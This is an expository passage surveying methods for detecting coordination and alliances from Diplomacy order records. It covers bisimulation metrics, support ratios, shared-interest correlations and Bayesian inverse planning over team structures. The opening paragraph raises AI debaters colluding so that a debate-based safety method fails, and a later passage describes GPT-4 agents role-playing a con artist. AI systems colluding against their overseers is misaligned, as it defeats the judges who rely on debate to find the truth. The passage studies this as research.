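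For some purposes, the missing mental states may not matter. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that AI systems could together pursue a goal that none of them has individually. One of their examples is debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters in effect worked together, even without anything like a shared intention.

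The players' mental states matter more to someone who wants to know whether one of them betrayed an ally. If England withholds support from France in the fall and France attacks England the next year, the orders show the attack but not whether France believed England had owed it the support or simply saw that the English coast was open.

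## Recovering who controls which units from joint orders

A game record lists the owner of every unit, but not what the players believed. Memarian and colleagues used a large set of human games to test how well a measure based only on the orders reflects that ownership.

Their interest is wider than Diplomacy. Nobody in a large society can keep track of every individual, so people deal with "the bank" or "the ministry" instead of each clerk. Memarian and colleagues want a program to carry out this kind of agent abstraction for itself. The program uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

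Abstraction in reinforcement learning usually means grouping situations so that a learner can apply what it learned in one to another. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a dissertation, covers only a single learner and names multi-agent settings as a key direction for further work. Chandrasekaran et al., in *Robust Model Equivalence Using Stochastic Bisimulation for N-Agent Interactive DIDs*, study several agents, up to 20 in their tests, but they compress the models one agent holds of the others. Memarian and colleagues compress the other agents' joint actions.

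### Distances between states

Their starting point is the *bisimulation metric*, a measure of how differently two states behave. A state is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. This is a very strict standard, because a tiny difference in one probability is enough to break it. A metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, give the standard formula:

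*d*(*x*, *y*) = max over *a* of [ |*R*(*x*, *a*) − *R*(*y*, *a*)| + γ *W*(*P*(*x*, *a*), *P*(*y*, *a*)) ]

Here *R*(*x*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *x*, and *P*(*x*, *a*) gives the probabilities of the states that may follow. The discount factor γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by *d*, that probability must move between states to turn one set of probabilities into the other. Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, the distance between two states is set by the action on which they differ most.

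The distance *d* appears on both sides of the formula because *W* depends on it. The solution is a *fixed point*, a set of distances that the formula leaves unchanged. One way to find it is to start with every distance at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until the distances stop changing.

Suppose there is only one action and γ is 0.9. State *x* has a reward of 1.0, state *y* has a reward of 0.9, and both lead to the same final state, so the distance between them is 0.1. States *u* and *v* have equal rewards, but *u* always leads to *x*, while *v* leads to *x* or *y* with equal probability. Turning one set of probabilities into the other means moving half the probability a distance of 0.1, for a total of 0.05. The distance between *u* and *v* is therefore 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

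*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the best total rewards a learner can expect from two states differ by no more than the distance between the states. A learner that confuses *u* with *v* therefore misjudges the best total reward it can expect by at most 0.045.

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) presents a version of the formula that compares states under one shared policy (a rule for choosing actions) instead of taking the maximum over actions. Le Lan and colleagues describe another variant, *lax* bisimulation, in which an action in one state may match a different action in the other.

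### From states to other agents' joint actions

An agent that learns alongside other learners has the additional problem that the result of its action depends on what they do, and their behaviour keeps changing as they learn. To address this, Memarian and colleagues define new bisimulation metrics on the other agents' joint actions, aiming to separate those that need different treatment and merge the rest.

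In this example, Germany is the learner. The English fleet holds in the North Sea, and the French army in Belgium either holds or supports a fleet move to Holland that England never orders. The support has no effect, so the two joint actions lead to the same position whatever Germany does. If only the position matters, Germany can treat them as one. But Germany could also infer from the wasted support that France expected an English attack. To keep this information, a metric needs a state that includes recent orders as well as unit positions.

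Memarian and colleagues analyse a much simpler version, which they describe as crude. It distinguishes the joint actions that the learner has experienced. This most naturally means that the learner keeps a separate entry for each joint action it has met and none for the many possible ones that have never occurred. Such a metric ignores what joint actions do, so it would count the French hold and the wasted French support separately.

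Even so, a shorter list of possible joint actions helps the learner. *Regret* is the reward a learner loses, compared with the best policy, while it is still finding out how its environment works. *Minimax regret* is the lowest regret that a learning method can guarantee in the worst case. Suppose the learner has three actions and the others have 25 joint actions. In each state, the learner may have to learn the results of 75 combinations. If only six of the 25 joint actions ever occur, that number falls to 18. The learner then needs less experience to cover them all, and fewer combinations can cause an unexpectedly large loss in the worst case.

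Memarian and colleagues show that the abstraction improves minimax regret by a factor they call intuitive, and they use this *compression factor* as a possible sign of higher-level agency. The paper's two published abstracts do not state the factor's formula. The idea is that independent agents can produce almost any combination of actions, while a common controller uses only the combinations that serve its plan.

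The guarantee holds only if players never use the combinations they have not used so far. If two allies have not attacked each other in ten turns, a learner that keeps no entry for such an attack would be unprepared for the first betrayal.

### An illustration with two units

The simplest measure of compression is the number of possible joint actions divided by the number that occur. This ratio is an illustration, and the paper's compression factor may differ.

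Two units with five legal orders each have 25 possible pairs of orders. If only 6 pairs occur in a long record, the ratio of possible to observed pairs is 25/6, or about 4.2. If 20 pairs occur, it is 1.25. The higher ratio suggests that the two units' orders are not chosen independently.

This ratio may reflect only habit, though. Suppose one unit only ever uses two of its five orders and the other only uses three. If all six possible pairs occur, the ratio is again 4.2, although neither unit's order depends on the other's. If each unit uses all five of its orders, six pairs are strong evidence of coordination, because there must be at least five. A researcher therefore needs to know which orders each unit uses on its own to interpret the ratio.

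A short record creates another false signal. Ten turns can include at most ten of the 25 possible pairs of orders, so the ratio is at least 2.5 whatever the units do. The table gives the average result for two units that each choose among their five orders at random.

| Recorded turns | Average number of different pairs | 25 divided by that number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 17.7 | 1.4 |
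| 100 | 24.6 | 1.02 |

This problem is worse on a real board. Two units with about 26 possible orders each have about 676 possible pairs of orders. A ten-year game has 20 movement turns, so the ratio is at least 33.8 for any two units that survive to the end, even if their owners are at war. The legal orders also change whenever the units move.

Researchers can get a longer record by combining games. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, assembled 156,468 games, including 33,279 no-press games on the standard map, to train DipNet, a program that imitates human players. But different people usually play England from one game to the next, so a combined record shows how people tend to play a power rather than how one person coordinates its units.

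### What the Diplomacy test found

Memarian and colleagues applied their compression measure to human games and found a strong positive correlation with the degree to which the units actually reduce to the players who control them. For example, six units reduce to one agent if a single player controls them all, but only to three if three players do.

The abstracts do not report the size of the correlation, the number of games, or any correction for habits or short records. The result shows that joint orders contain information about who commands the units, but it does not sort the units by owner. At the start of the game, the 22 units can be divided into one group of four and six groups of three in about 1.4 trillion ways. A measure could be higher on average for units that share a commander and still put many units in the wrong group.

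DipNet, a program that predicts a power's orders one unit at a time, provides separate evidence that a player's orders to different units depend on one another. It got 61.3% of orders right when Paquette and colleagues gave it the human player's actual orders for the earlier units, and 47.5% when it had to rely on its own predictions for them. Part of this gap of almost 14 percentage points arises because one wrong prediction makes later ones more likely to be wrong, so the gap doesn't measure coordination alone.

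Memarian and colleagues also report using their measure to identify key moments of stronger top-down control. A player has full control of every unit on every turn, so changes in authority can't explain changes in the measure. It presumably rose when the units' orders depended more on one another, as happens when four armies combine in one attack. But it might also rise when a player has few sensible choices, such as when an enemy has surrounded all the player's units. The abstracts don't describe the board positions at those moments.

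### Why success with units may not carry over to alliances

A good first test is to recover which units each power controls, because the answer is already known and every game in a large archive provides more examples. One person writes all the orders for a power, so its units should be about as well coordinated as any in Diplomacy. A method that could not detect this coordination would be unlikely to detect an alliance.

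A method that correctly infers which units each player controls could still fail to identify alliances. One player's units pursue the same goal every turn, while allies may coordinate two units in the spring and none in the fall. A power's units also start the game close together, so a method could score well by grouping neighbours. Grouping neighbours could mistake enemies for allies later in the game, when the nearest foreign unit often belongs to an enemy.

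The official two-player game would be a useful intermediate check. The controller of each unit is still known, but one player commands England, France and Russia, so units under the same control differ in colour and are not all in the same part of the map.

Common openings are another difficulty. *Blast From The Past*, a collection of articles from old Diplomacy magazines, counts 92 distinct ways for England to order its three units on the first turn. Agar's *English Opening Strategy* reports that four of them account for 92.12% of some 2,132 recorded British postal games. Some of this concentration comes from good planning, and some comes from players reading the same advice. A method that uses only the size of the set of openings played can't separate a plan made for a particular game from one that thousands of players have copied.

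Copied openings make powers look coordinated with each other too. *A Statistical Look at 1901*, by The Scribe, covers 600 games played through internet servers between 1993 and 1997. Turkey opened with an army in Bulgaria in 99.8% of them. In 82.0%, Austria moved its army from Budapest to Serbia and its fleet from Trieste to Albania. The two openings must therefore have occurred together in about 82% of games, whether or not the Austrian and Turkish players had communicated.

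Later in the game, players respond to the same events. Paquette and colleagues note that when one power takes the lead, the others fairly often work together to stop it. If Turkey reaches 16 centres, Italy and Austria will both turn their units to face it, and the range of joint orders will narrow. They might have agreed on a defence, or each might have seen the threat and made the obvious move independently.

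### Shuffled comparisons

To test for alliances, a researcher must estimate how small the set of joint orders would be if the players had not coordinated. One way is to shuffle the record by keeping each unit's orders but pairing them at random, so that an English order from one turn goes with a French order from another. Shuffling preserves the length of the record and how often each unit received each order, but removes the connection between different units' orders.

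Suppose that over ten turns, two units each use one order five times and another order five times. In the real record their orders always match, so only two different pairs occur. Pairing the orders at random would produce all four possible pairs in 125 cases out of 126. Ten turns are therefore enough to show that the match is unlikely to be chance, although the raw ratio could not have shown this.

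In Agar's figures for the four common English openings, the London fleet goes to the North Sea and the Edinburgh fleet to the Norwegian Sea in 67% of games. In the other 33%, London goes to the English Channel and Edinburgh to the North Sea. A rough shuffle keeps these percentages but pairs the two fleets' orders at random. Both fleets would then try to enter the North Sea in about 22% of games and block each other. This never happens in the four common openings. It may happen in some rarer ones, but they make up less than 8% of all games. The difference between the shuffled and real games correctly indicates that one player commands both fleets.

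The same procedure finds no link between the Austrian and Turkish openings. If they were paired at random, they would occur together in 81.8% of games. Given how often each occurs, the actual rate must be between 81.8% and 82.0%. A pact between the two players could hardly change that rate, so these orders are useless as evidence for or against one.

Shuffling can go wrong if the record combines different groups of players. Suppose players on one website nearly always open cautiously and players on another nearly always attack. In the combined record, cautious English openings go with cautious French ones. Shuffling across the two sites removes this pattern, so the pattern looks like coordination. Anthony and colleagues dealt with a related effect when they trained programs against a mixture of the programs' earlier versions. A network that predicts each player's orders separately loses the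 correlations in such a mixture, so they drew all the opponents in a game from the same version. Researchers studying human games should shuffle only within one group of players.

### State-matched comparisons

Shuffling orders across different positions also removes shared reactions to the board. If Italy and Austria both turn to face Turkey in the same year, pairing the Italian orders with Austrian orders from a quieter year will make the real orders look coordinated, even if the two players acted independently. Researchers should therefore swap orders only between games that have reached the same position. If the Italian and Austrian orders still fit together better in the real games than in the swapped ones, the board alone does not explain the better fit.

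What remains to be explained depends on whether players can negotiate privately. *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization* (2022) notes that in no-press play everyone can see the full state of the game after each turn, so researchers can treat each turn as a separate game in which all players choose at once. In full-press play, two games can have the same position and the same past orders while England and France have privately made a deal in only one of them. A state-matched test could detect that kind of difference.

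In no-press play, players can coordinate only through what they have all seen. Once the researcher has matched the complete history of orders, even loyal allies choose independently of each other, so the test cannot detect their alliance. The comparison should match the position but let the earlier orders vary, because the alliance formed through those orders. DipNet's results suggest that earlier orders matter most for supports. Leaving out the previous turn's orders lowered its accuracy on all orders by only one percentage point, from 61.3% to 60.3%. For a support order by the sixteenth unit in the sequence, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 25.9%.

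Exact matches between games soon become scarce. *FvA Opening Database* (RoganJosh, 2020) covers openings in a two-player variant and stops at the end of the first game year, beyond which even the most common combinations of openings had too few games for any statistics. Positions diverge much faster with seven players.

Researchers would then have to match positions that are similar but not identical, and they could use a bisimulation metric to define similarity. They would have to choose whose reward the metric uses, since two positions that offer France the same prospects may be very different for Germany. They would also have to predict how all the other players will respond. A simpler approach is to match only the part of the map around the units in question, but this could miss a distant threat that both players are reacting to.

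Even a perfect match would leave one ambiguity, because enemies' orders also depend on each other. If France and Germany have fought over Burgundy for three years, each will have learned when the other tends to attack, and their orders may be as closely linked as those of two allies. A researcher cannot distinguish the two cases from the size of the set of joint orders, and has to look at what the orders do, above all at cross-power supports.

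## Support orders and correlated interests as signs of alliance

Supports for another power's units are the clearest sign of cooperation in an order record, because a player gives up a unit's turn to help someone else. In no-press games, where players cannot send messages, they also use orders to show one another what they want, so a support that changes nothing on the board may still have been useful as a signal.

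### Signalling through orders

Paquette and colleagues list several ways players can communicate without messages. A player can declare war by placing units where they threaten a neighbour, propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, or suggest a move by supporting or convoying it. A player can also propose a draw by ordering a convoy of someone's army to Switzerland, which no unit can enter.

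Some signals are orders that cannot work. Russia might order its army in St. Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London. Neither place is next to London, so the order has no effect, but France can take it as a suggestion to attack England. Some no-press games let players submit invalid orders, while others accept only valid ones. In 2025, Xu and colleagues counted invalid orders among the game's tacit signals. But Paquette and colleagues standardised their archive with software that rules out invalid orders, so an observer who relies on that archive would probably miss this kind of signal.

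Signals are also hard to interpret. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, asked three expert players to review games by four programs without knowing which program was which. Each expert saw 28 games. Two thought one version of Diplodocus cooperated well, and one of the two praised its clear signals, including its choice of which units to build. The third rated its cooperation poor and complained of "meaningless signaling supports". The experts reviewed different games, which may explain part of the disagreement.

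Another program in the study, BRBot, offered help to nearly everyone. One expert objected that a player who signals friendship to every other power might as well not signal at all, especially if it still attacks them when it can. An observer should therefore compare how often France supports England with how often it supports the other powers it could reach.

### Cross-power supports in human games and early programs

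The archive that Paquette and colleagues assembled for DipNet in 2019 was the first large collection of Diplomacy games. It holds 33,279 no-press games, 105,266 full-press games, 1,290 games with only public messages and 16,633 games on non-standard maps. It does not include the text of any messages.

DipNet received the current position and the orders from the previous movement turn. Paquette and colleagues encoded those orders so that the program could infer which powers were friendly with each other. If a French army in Belgium supported an English fleet's move to German-held Holland, the encoding would record an army, France as its owner, a support order, England as the friendly power and Germany as the opponent. It would also record the owner of Holland's supply centre. The researchers found that one turn of previous orders was enough to infer current relationships.

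This encoding treats every support as friendly, whatever the reason for it. Anthony and colleagues later replaced the labels with the previous position and a representation of recent orders that the network learned. Accuracy in predicting human no-press orders rose slightly, from 62.0% to 62.5%, so the network did not need labels marking friends and opponents in advance.

To study cooperation, Paquette and colleagues calculated two ratios. The first is the share of all support orders that go to another power's unit:

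cross-power support ratio = cross-power supports / all supports

The second is the share of those cross-power supports that are *effective*, meaning that the supported attack or defence would have failed without them:

effective ratio = effective cross-power supports / cross-power supports

France's support for the attack on Holland is effective if the German army there holds without support. It is ineffective, because it makes no difference, if a second German army supports the one in Holland or if the army in Holland has left. France gives the same order in all three cases, perhaps with the same intention.

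The table gives the results for human games and for 1,000 games played by each version of DipNet. The last column multiplies the two ratios to show how many of every 1,000 support orders were both cross-power and effective.

| Games | Cross-power support ratio | Effective ratio | Effective cross-power supports per 1,000 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11.3 |
| Humans, public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% | 14.3 |
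| Humans, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34.0 |
| DipNet, trained to imitate humans | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| DipNet, trained further by playing itself | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |
| DipNet without the previous orders | 7.3% | 7.5% | 5.5 |
| DipNet without the board | 12.1% | 0.62% | 0.8 |

Human players supported one another about equally often with and without private messages, but their supports were three times as likely to be effective when they could talk. Paquette and colleagues conclude that communication makes cooperation more effective. This is plausible, but players chose which kind of game to join, and people who like to negotiate may also be better at cooperating. Signalling could also explain some of the gap. A player who can't send messages may support a unit that nobody is attacking just to make an offer, whereas a player who can may send a message and use the supporting unit for something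 else.

The first ratio is weak evidence of alliance by itself. One version of DipNet did not receive the board state as input, though it still had a filter that removed illegal orders. It gave 12.1% of its supports to other powers, close to the human figure, but almost none of those supports affected the outcome. An observer who only counted supports would have seen many signs of alliance, even though the program could not predict what its supports would do.

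Self-play training made DipNet's cross-power supports more frequent but less effective, although its overall strength hardly changed. These results describe early programs, and DipNet's rates should not be taken as typical of later ones. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, which ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website. Two leading human players averaged 39.1% of the points against six copies of DipNet and 5.7% against six copies of SearchBot, where an equal share would be 14.3%. In 2022, a version of Diplodocus came first in a tournament with human players.

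Anthony and colleagues used a measure closer to coordination, counting a cross-power support as *successful* if the other player gave the matching order, whether or not the support changed the result. If a second German army saves Holland, the French support is successful but not effective, because it didn't change the result. Success is the better measure of whether France anticipated the English order. Supports for a unit that stays put need more careful interpretation, because many units would have stayed put anyway.

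Programs that Anthony and colleagues trained with their new method gave other powers' units much less support in place and much more support for moves. A single total of support orders would have hidden these opposite changes. Anthony and colleagues also measured how often powers within reach of each other avoided conflict, and how well conflict on one turn predicted conflict on the next. The new training made peace rarer, but who was fighting whom stayed about as stable from turn to turn as before.

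All these figures pool many pairs of players. To identify an alliance, a researcher has to count supports in each direction for each pair, as Niculae and colleagues do when they define friendships by mutual support.

### Estimating whose interests rise and fall together

Supports are only visible after someone has given them. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, start from the position instead and ask which players are likely to gain or lose together. Their aim is to explain a program's choices to people. They use two neural networks from Anthony and colleagues: a policy network, which gives the probability that a player will choose each set of orders, and a value network, which estimates each player's prospects in a position. The procedure has three steps:

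1. Draw a set of orders for each of the seven players from the policy network.
2. Carry out the orders and use the value network to estimate each player's utility in the new position.
3. Return to the original position and repeat many times. The result is a table with one row for each simulated turn and one column for each player.

Orner and colleagues use such tables in two ways. To explain a particular action, they make one player choose it in every simulation while the others continue to follow the policy network. They then average each column. If *u*ⱼₘ is player *j*'s utility in simulation *m*, the expected utility of action *a* for player *j* is approximately

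U*ⱼ*(*a*) ≈ (1/*k*) Σ *u*ⱼₘ

where *k* is the number of simulations. This shows what the action is worth to the player who takes it and to everyone else. In one of their examples, Austria attacks Venice and helps Turkey to keep Italy out of Constantinople. The averages present the action as friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy.

To estimate relationships, they let all seven players follow the policy network and calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. They call this Shared Interests Correlation Analysis (SICA). For players *i* and *j*, the correlation is

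*r* = Σ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*ᵢ)(*u*ⱼ − *ū*ⱼ) / √[Σ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*ᵢ)² · Σ(*u*ⱼ − *ū*ⱼ)²]

where *ū* is a player's average utility. A value of 1 means that the two utilities rise and fall in exact proportion, and −1 means that one rises as the other falls. Orner and colleagues interpret a high correlation as friendliness, but only where one player's actions can affect the other's prospects. England and Turkey might both do well when Russia does badly while being too far apart to help each other.

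### An example with three outcomes

Suppose the simulations produce three equally likely outcomes with these utilities:

| Player | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Average | Differences from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | −1, 0, +1 |
| England | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Germany | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | +1, 0, −1 |

For France and England, the products of the differences are 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. Each player's squared differences also add up to 2, so the correlation is 2/√(2 × 2) = 1. For France and Germany, the products add up to −2, so the correlation is −1. England and Germany also have a correlation of −1. By this measure, France and England are perfect friends and Germany is the enemy of both.

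The same example shows how to value an action by the change in each power's expected utility. If a French support order for the English fleet changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 50%, 30% and 20% to 20%, 30% and 50%, France's expected utility rises from 5.7 to 6.3 and England's from 4.7 to 5.3. Germany's falls from 4.3 to 3.7.

An alliance between England and France could produce this table and its correlations, but so could Russian attacks on Germany. If England and France are allied, they might fail to coordinate in outcome A, make a little progress in B, and succeed in a joint attack in C. Alternatively, Russia might leave Germany alone in A, attack with one army in B, and attack with three in C. England and France would then each take whatever Germany could no longer defend, without helping each other or having any agreement.

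The simulations contain no new agreements, because each player's orders come from a separate draw. The policy network can use the previous turn's orders, so past supports may influence its predictions. But a private deal for the coming turn cannot affect the draws. The correlations mostly measure whether the position gives two players parallel interests.

An alliance can also produce a negative correlation. Suppose England and France would each have a utility of 4 if they fought each other. They agree to attack Germany instead, and the only uncertainty is how they will divide the gains, which could leave France with 7 and England with 5, both with 6, or France with 5 and England with 7. Both are better off in every case than if they had fought, but their utilities have a correlation of −1. The calculation subtracts each player's average, which removes the benefit both get from the agreement.

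Two players whose estimated utilities have a correlation of zero may have more compatible interests than the average pair. Anthony and colleagues trained their networks on game results that add up to 1 across the seven players. If the estimated utilities also have a constant sum and all vary by the same amount, the average correlation between two players must be −1/6, or about −0.17.

### Comparison with human judgements

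Orner and colleagues tested the correlations on 30 randomly generated Diplomacy positions, some with centres spread fairly evenly and others with one or two dominant powers. A strong player and an intermediate player each took the viewpoint of one power and named its two most friendly and two most hostile rivals, though they could leave the second place blank. Orner and colleagues then ranked the rivals by correlation and scored the ranking by how near the top it placed the player's choices, with 1 as a perfect score.

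| Judgement | Random ranking | Ranking by number of centres | Ranking by correlation | Ranking by the other annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player's enemies | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Strong player's friends | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Intermediate player's enemies | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Intermediate player's friends | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The correlations did better than both chance and counting centres in all four comparisons. They were weakest at identifying the strong player's friends, the judgement that matters most for detecting alliances. On that task, their ranking was only about a fifth of the way from random to perfect.

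The annotations could not have shown whether the correlations detect real alliances, because the annotators judged positions, not relationships between actual players. A better test would use finished full-press games whose messages show who had agreed to work together. Orner and colleagues expect their scores to fall if the simulated players do not behave like humans.

Their user study tested whether the explanations help people. It included 23 participants who knew the rules, after excluding three who failed checks. Each participant rated two possible sets of orders for each of three positions, before and after seeing an explanation. When the explanation gave the correlations and expected utilities, 65% of participants became more willing to choose the orders with the higher expected utility, and 9% became less willing. On a separate question, 36% reported a better understanding of how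 the orders would affect friends and enemies, compared with 23% of those who saw only the other players' most probable orders and 41% of those who saw both kinds of explanation.

The explanations clearly influenced participants, but the study does not show that participants became better at recognising allies. It judged their choices by the same value estimates it had shown them, and it relied on their own ratings of their understanding.

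To capture relationships that form through talk, the Diplomacy simulations would need to include conversations, as the simulations in a second experiment did. In that experiment, three GPT-4 agents suspected of a robbery exchange private messages, then each declares the others innocent or guilty. Orner and colleagues instructed one to act as a con artist, one as a trusting "simple person", and one as a politician who dislikes manipulators. The correlations showed the politician and the simple person cooperating against the con artist. When a second politician replaced the con artist, the pattern became more balanced, although the payoffs had not changed.

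### Which explanations the signs can separate

Support orders and correlations between interests are more useful considered together than separately. If England and France keep supporting each other despite strongly opposed interests, parallel interests become a less likely explanation, so the supports are much stronger evidence of an agreement than they would be if the two powers' interests were closely aligned. The table applies this to the four explanations for matching orders: one controller, an agreement, parallel interests and chance.

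| Sign | What it helps to separate | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Supports that repeatedly match the other player's orders | Chance from the other three | One controller, an agreement or parallel interests |
| A signal with no tactical use, followed by the move it suggested | Two players from one controller, who has no need to signal | An agreement, parallel interests or, after a single signal, chance |
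| Repeated supports that lower the supporting player's expected utility | Parallel interests from one controller or an agreement | One controller or an agreement; repayment would favour an agreement |
| A high correlation between utilities | Nothing by itself, but it shows that parallel interests could explain the orders | All four |

The expected-utility method could provide evidence that a power sacrifices some of its own prospects by supporting another. A researcher would compare France's prospects when it supports England with its prospects under its best alternative. However, the value network learned from complete games. If players in those games often repaid supports, its estimate may already include the favour France can expect in return, so the comparison could miss the sacrifice.

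Both methods describe pairs of players. A cross-power support has one giver and one recipient, and SICA gives one number for each of the 21 pairs. If England supports France, France supports Italy and Italy supports England, the three may be following a common plan or may have made three separate deals.

Pairwise correlations can miss a three-way connection altogether. Suppose England, France and Italy each gain or lose a centre, and either all three gain or exactly one does, with the four possible results equally likely. Every pairwise correlation is zero, just as it would be if the three results were independent, but anyone who knows what happened to two of the players can work out what happened to the third.

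Even for two players, a correlation is not enough to identify a joint goal. If a single agent controlling both France and England sacrificed one French centre for two English ones, France would lose centres while England gained them. In the three-outcome example, C is the best outcome for an agent that wants the highest combined total, for a pair that wants to ruin Germany, and for two independent players who each want to grow. Inverse planning could distinguish these goals, but it requires a model of how players choose their orders.

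## Inferring shared plans by modelling how players choose

To apply inverse planning to a group, an observer supposes that certain players form a team, works out which orders they would then be likely to give, and compares these with the orders they actually gave. A *team structure* specifies which players are working together and which are playing alone. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each structure:

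P(structure | orders) ∝ P(orders | structure) × P(structure)

P(structure) is the *prior*, the probability the observer assigned to the structure before seeing the orders. P(orders | structure) is the *likelihood*, the probability of those orders if the structure is correct. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every structure, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

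### Two supports for the attack on Holland

Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that an observer considers only two explanations for why the French army in Belgium supported the English move to Holland. Either France is allied with England (prior 0.2) or the two countries merely have parallel interests (prior 0.8). An allied France would give this support with a probability of only 0.30, since the army has other useful things to do. A France with parallel interests would give it with a probability of 0.05.

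| Orders seen | Alliance | Parallel interests | Probability of alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| One support | 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Two supports | 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.018 | 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.018 / 0.020 = 0.90 |

Each support multiplies the odds of an alliance by six (0.30 divided by 0.05). A missing support is much weaker evidence. If the French army did something else on the first turn, the probability of an alliance would fall only from 0.20 to 0.16, because even an allied France usually uses the army elsewhere.

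The result depends heavily on the prior. An observer who started at 0.05 would reach 0.24 after one support and 0.65 after two. The result also depends on treating the two turns as independent evidence. If the attack fails and the position stays the same, any selfish reason France had for the first support still applies. If a France with parallel interests would repeat its support with a probability of 0.25, the second support would raise the probability of an alliance only from 0.60 to 0.64.

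The arithmetic is easy once the observer has the likelihoods. The research on inverse planning for groups is mainly about where to get them.

### Team structures made from simple plans

Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, calculate likelihoods by working out what each kind of team would do. Earlier work had mostly dealt with pairs, where an observer only has to decide whether each agent is cooperating or competing. With three or more agents, some may cooperate in order to compete with the others. Shum and colleagues represent these possibilities with three operations:

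- *Best response*: one player plans for itself alone, taking the others' behaviour as given.
- *Joint planning*: several players choose as if a single agent controlled them all and wanted the highest total reward. Each then carries out its own part.
- *Replace*: a fixed rule of behaviour takes the place of a player's decisions, so that the remaining players can treat that player as a predictable part of the environment.

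The operations can be nested. To model a Germany that expects an Anglo-French attack, an observer first replaces Germany with a simple rule, such as holding every unit in place, and works out England and France's joint plan against that rule. The observer then replaces England and France with that plan and finds Germany's best response. If the German army in the Ruhr supports Holland, it becomes more probable that Germany expects the attack, so German orders can be evidence of what Germany believes about England and France.

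Real players do not always choose the best action, so Shum and colleagues assume that better actions are merely more likely:

P(action | state, structure) ∝ exp(β × Q)

*Q* is the total future reward the action should bring under that structure, and β sets how reliably players choose well. Suppose three French orders have values of 2, 1 and 0. With β at 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β at 5, France chooses the best order more than 99% of the time. With β at 0, it chooses at random.

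Shum and colleagues tested the method on a hunting game with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare is worth one point to the hunter who catches it. A stag is worth 20 points, which the hunters who catch it share, but at least two hunters must enter its square at the same time. Thirty-seven people watched nine short scenes. At three moments in each scene, they rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. They also predicted the hunters' next moves.

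| Model | Correlation with ratings of cooperation | Correlation with predicted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all team structures, weighted by probability | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Single most likely team structure | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Best responses only, without joint planning | Not reported | 0.38 |

People and the model often identified a team after a single move, and both revised their judgements when a hunter who seemed to be helping to catch a stag went after a hare instead. The model's judgements tended to be more confident than people's. In one scene people recognised a team sooner than the model did, and giving cooperation a higher prior brought the model closer to their ratings.

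These correlations measure agreement with human viewers, not accuracy in finding teams whose membership is known. Cooperating hunters in the scenes also had to converge on the same square, which made cooperation easier to detect. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that a rule of thumb based on convergence might fail in other settings. It would mislead an observer of Diplomacy, where a German army and an English fleet may converge on Holland because they are fighting over it.

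The same operations can represent betrayal. In one of the structures Shum and colleagues describe, an agent prepares for a partner who is about to betray a group of three. But their experiments used only structures one level deep, so they did not test whether the method could recognise this situation.

### Inferring who is doing which task

Team members also have to divide up the work. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Too Many Cooks*, study this with simulated chefs who share a kitchen and cannot communicate. To make a salad, they must chop a tomato and some lettuce, put both on a plate and deliver it. In some kitchens a counter separates the chefs, so they have to pass ingredients across it.

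Their method, *Bayesian Delegation*, assigns a probability to each way of allocating agents to sub-tasks. Two chefs and two sub-tasks give four allocations, in two of which both chefs work on the same sub-task. The prior excludes sub-tasks that nobody can start yet and favours those that the chefs can finish quickly. After every step, each chef updates the probabilities:

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × ∏ P(actions at step *t* | state at step *t*, allocation)

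The symbol ∏ means that the chef multiplies the likelihoods for all the steps so far. Each chef then acts on the most probable allocation. If that allocation gives two chefs the same sub-task, each imagines a central planner directing them both and carries out its own part. If it gives them different sub-tasks, each predicts the other's movements and keeps out of the way. The calculation uses only what every chef can see, so an outside observer could make the same inference.

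Wang and colleagues compared the method with four alternatives in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps. Every chef in a team used the same method.

| Method | Average steps, two chefs | Average steps, three chefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, but no learning from actions | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Learning from actions, but a uniform prior | 50.4 | 56.8 |
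| No sharing of a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Each chef does whatever it can finish soonest | 71.1 | 75.9 |

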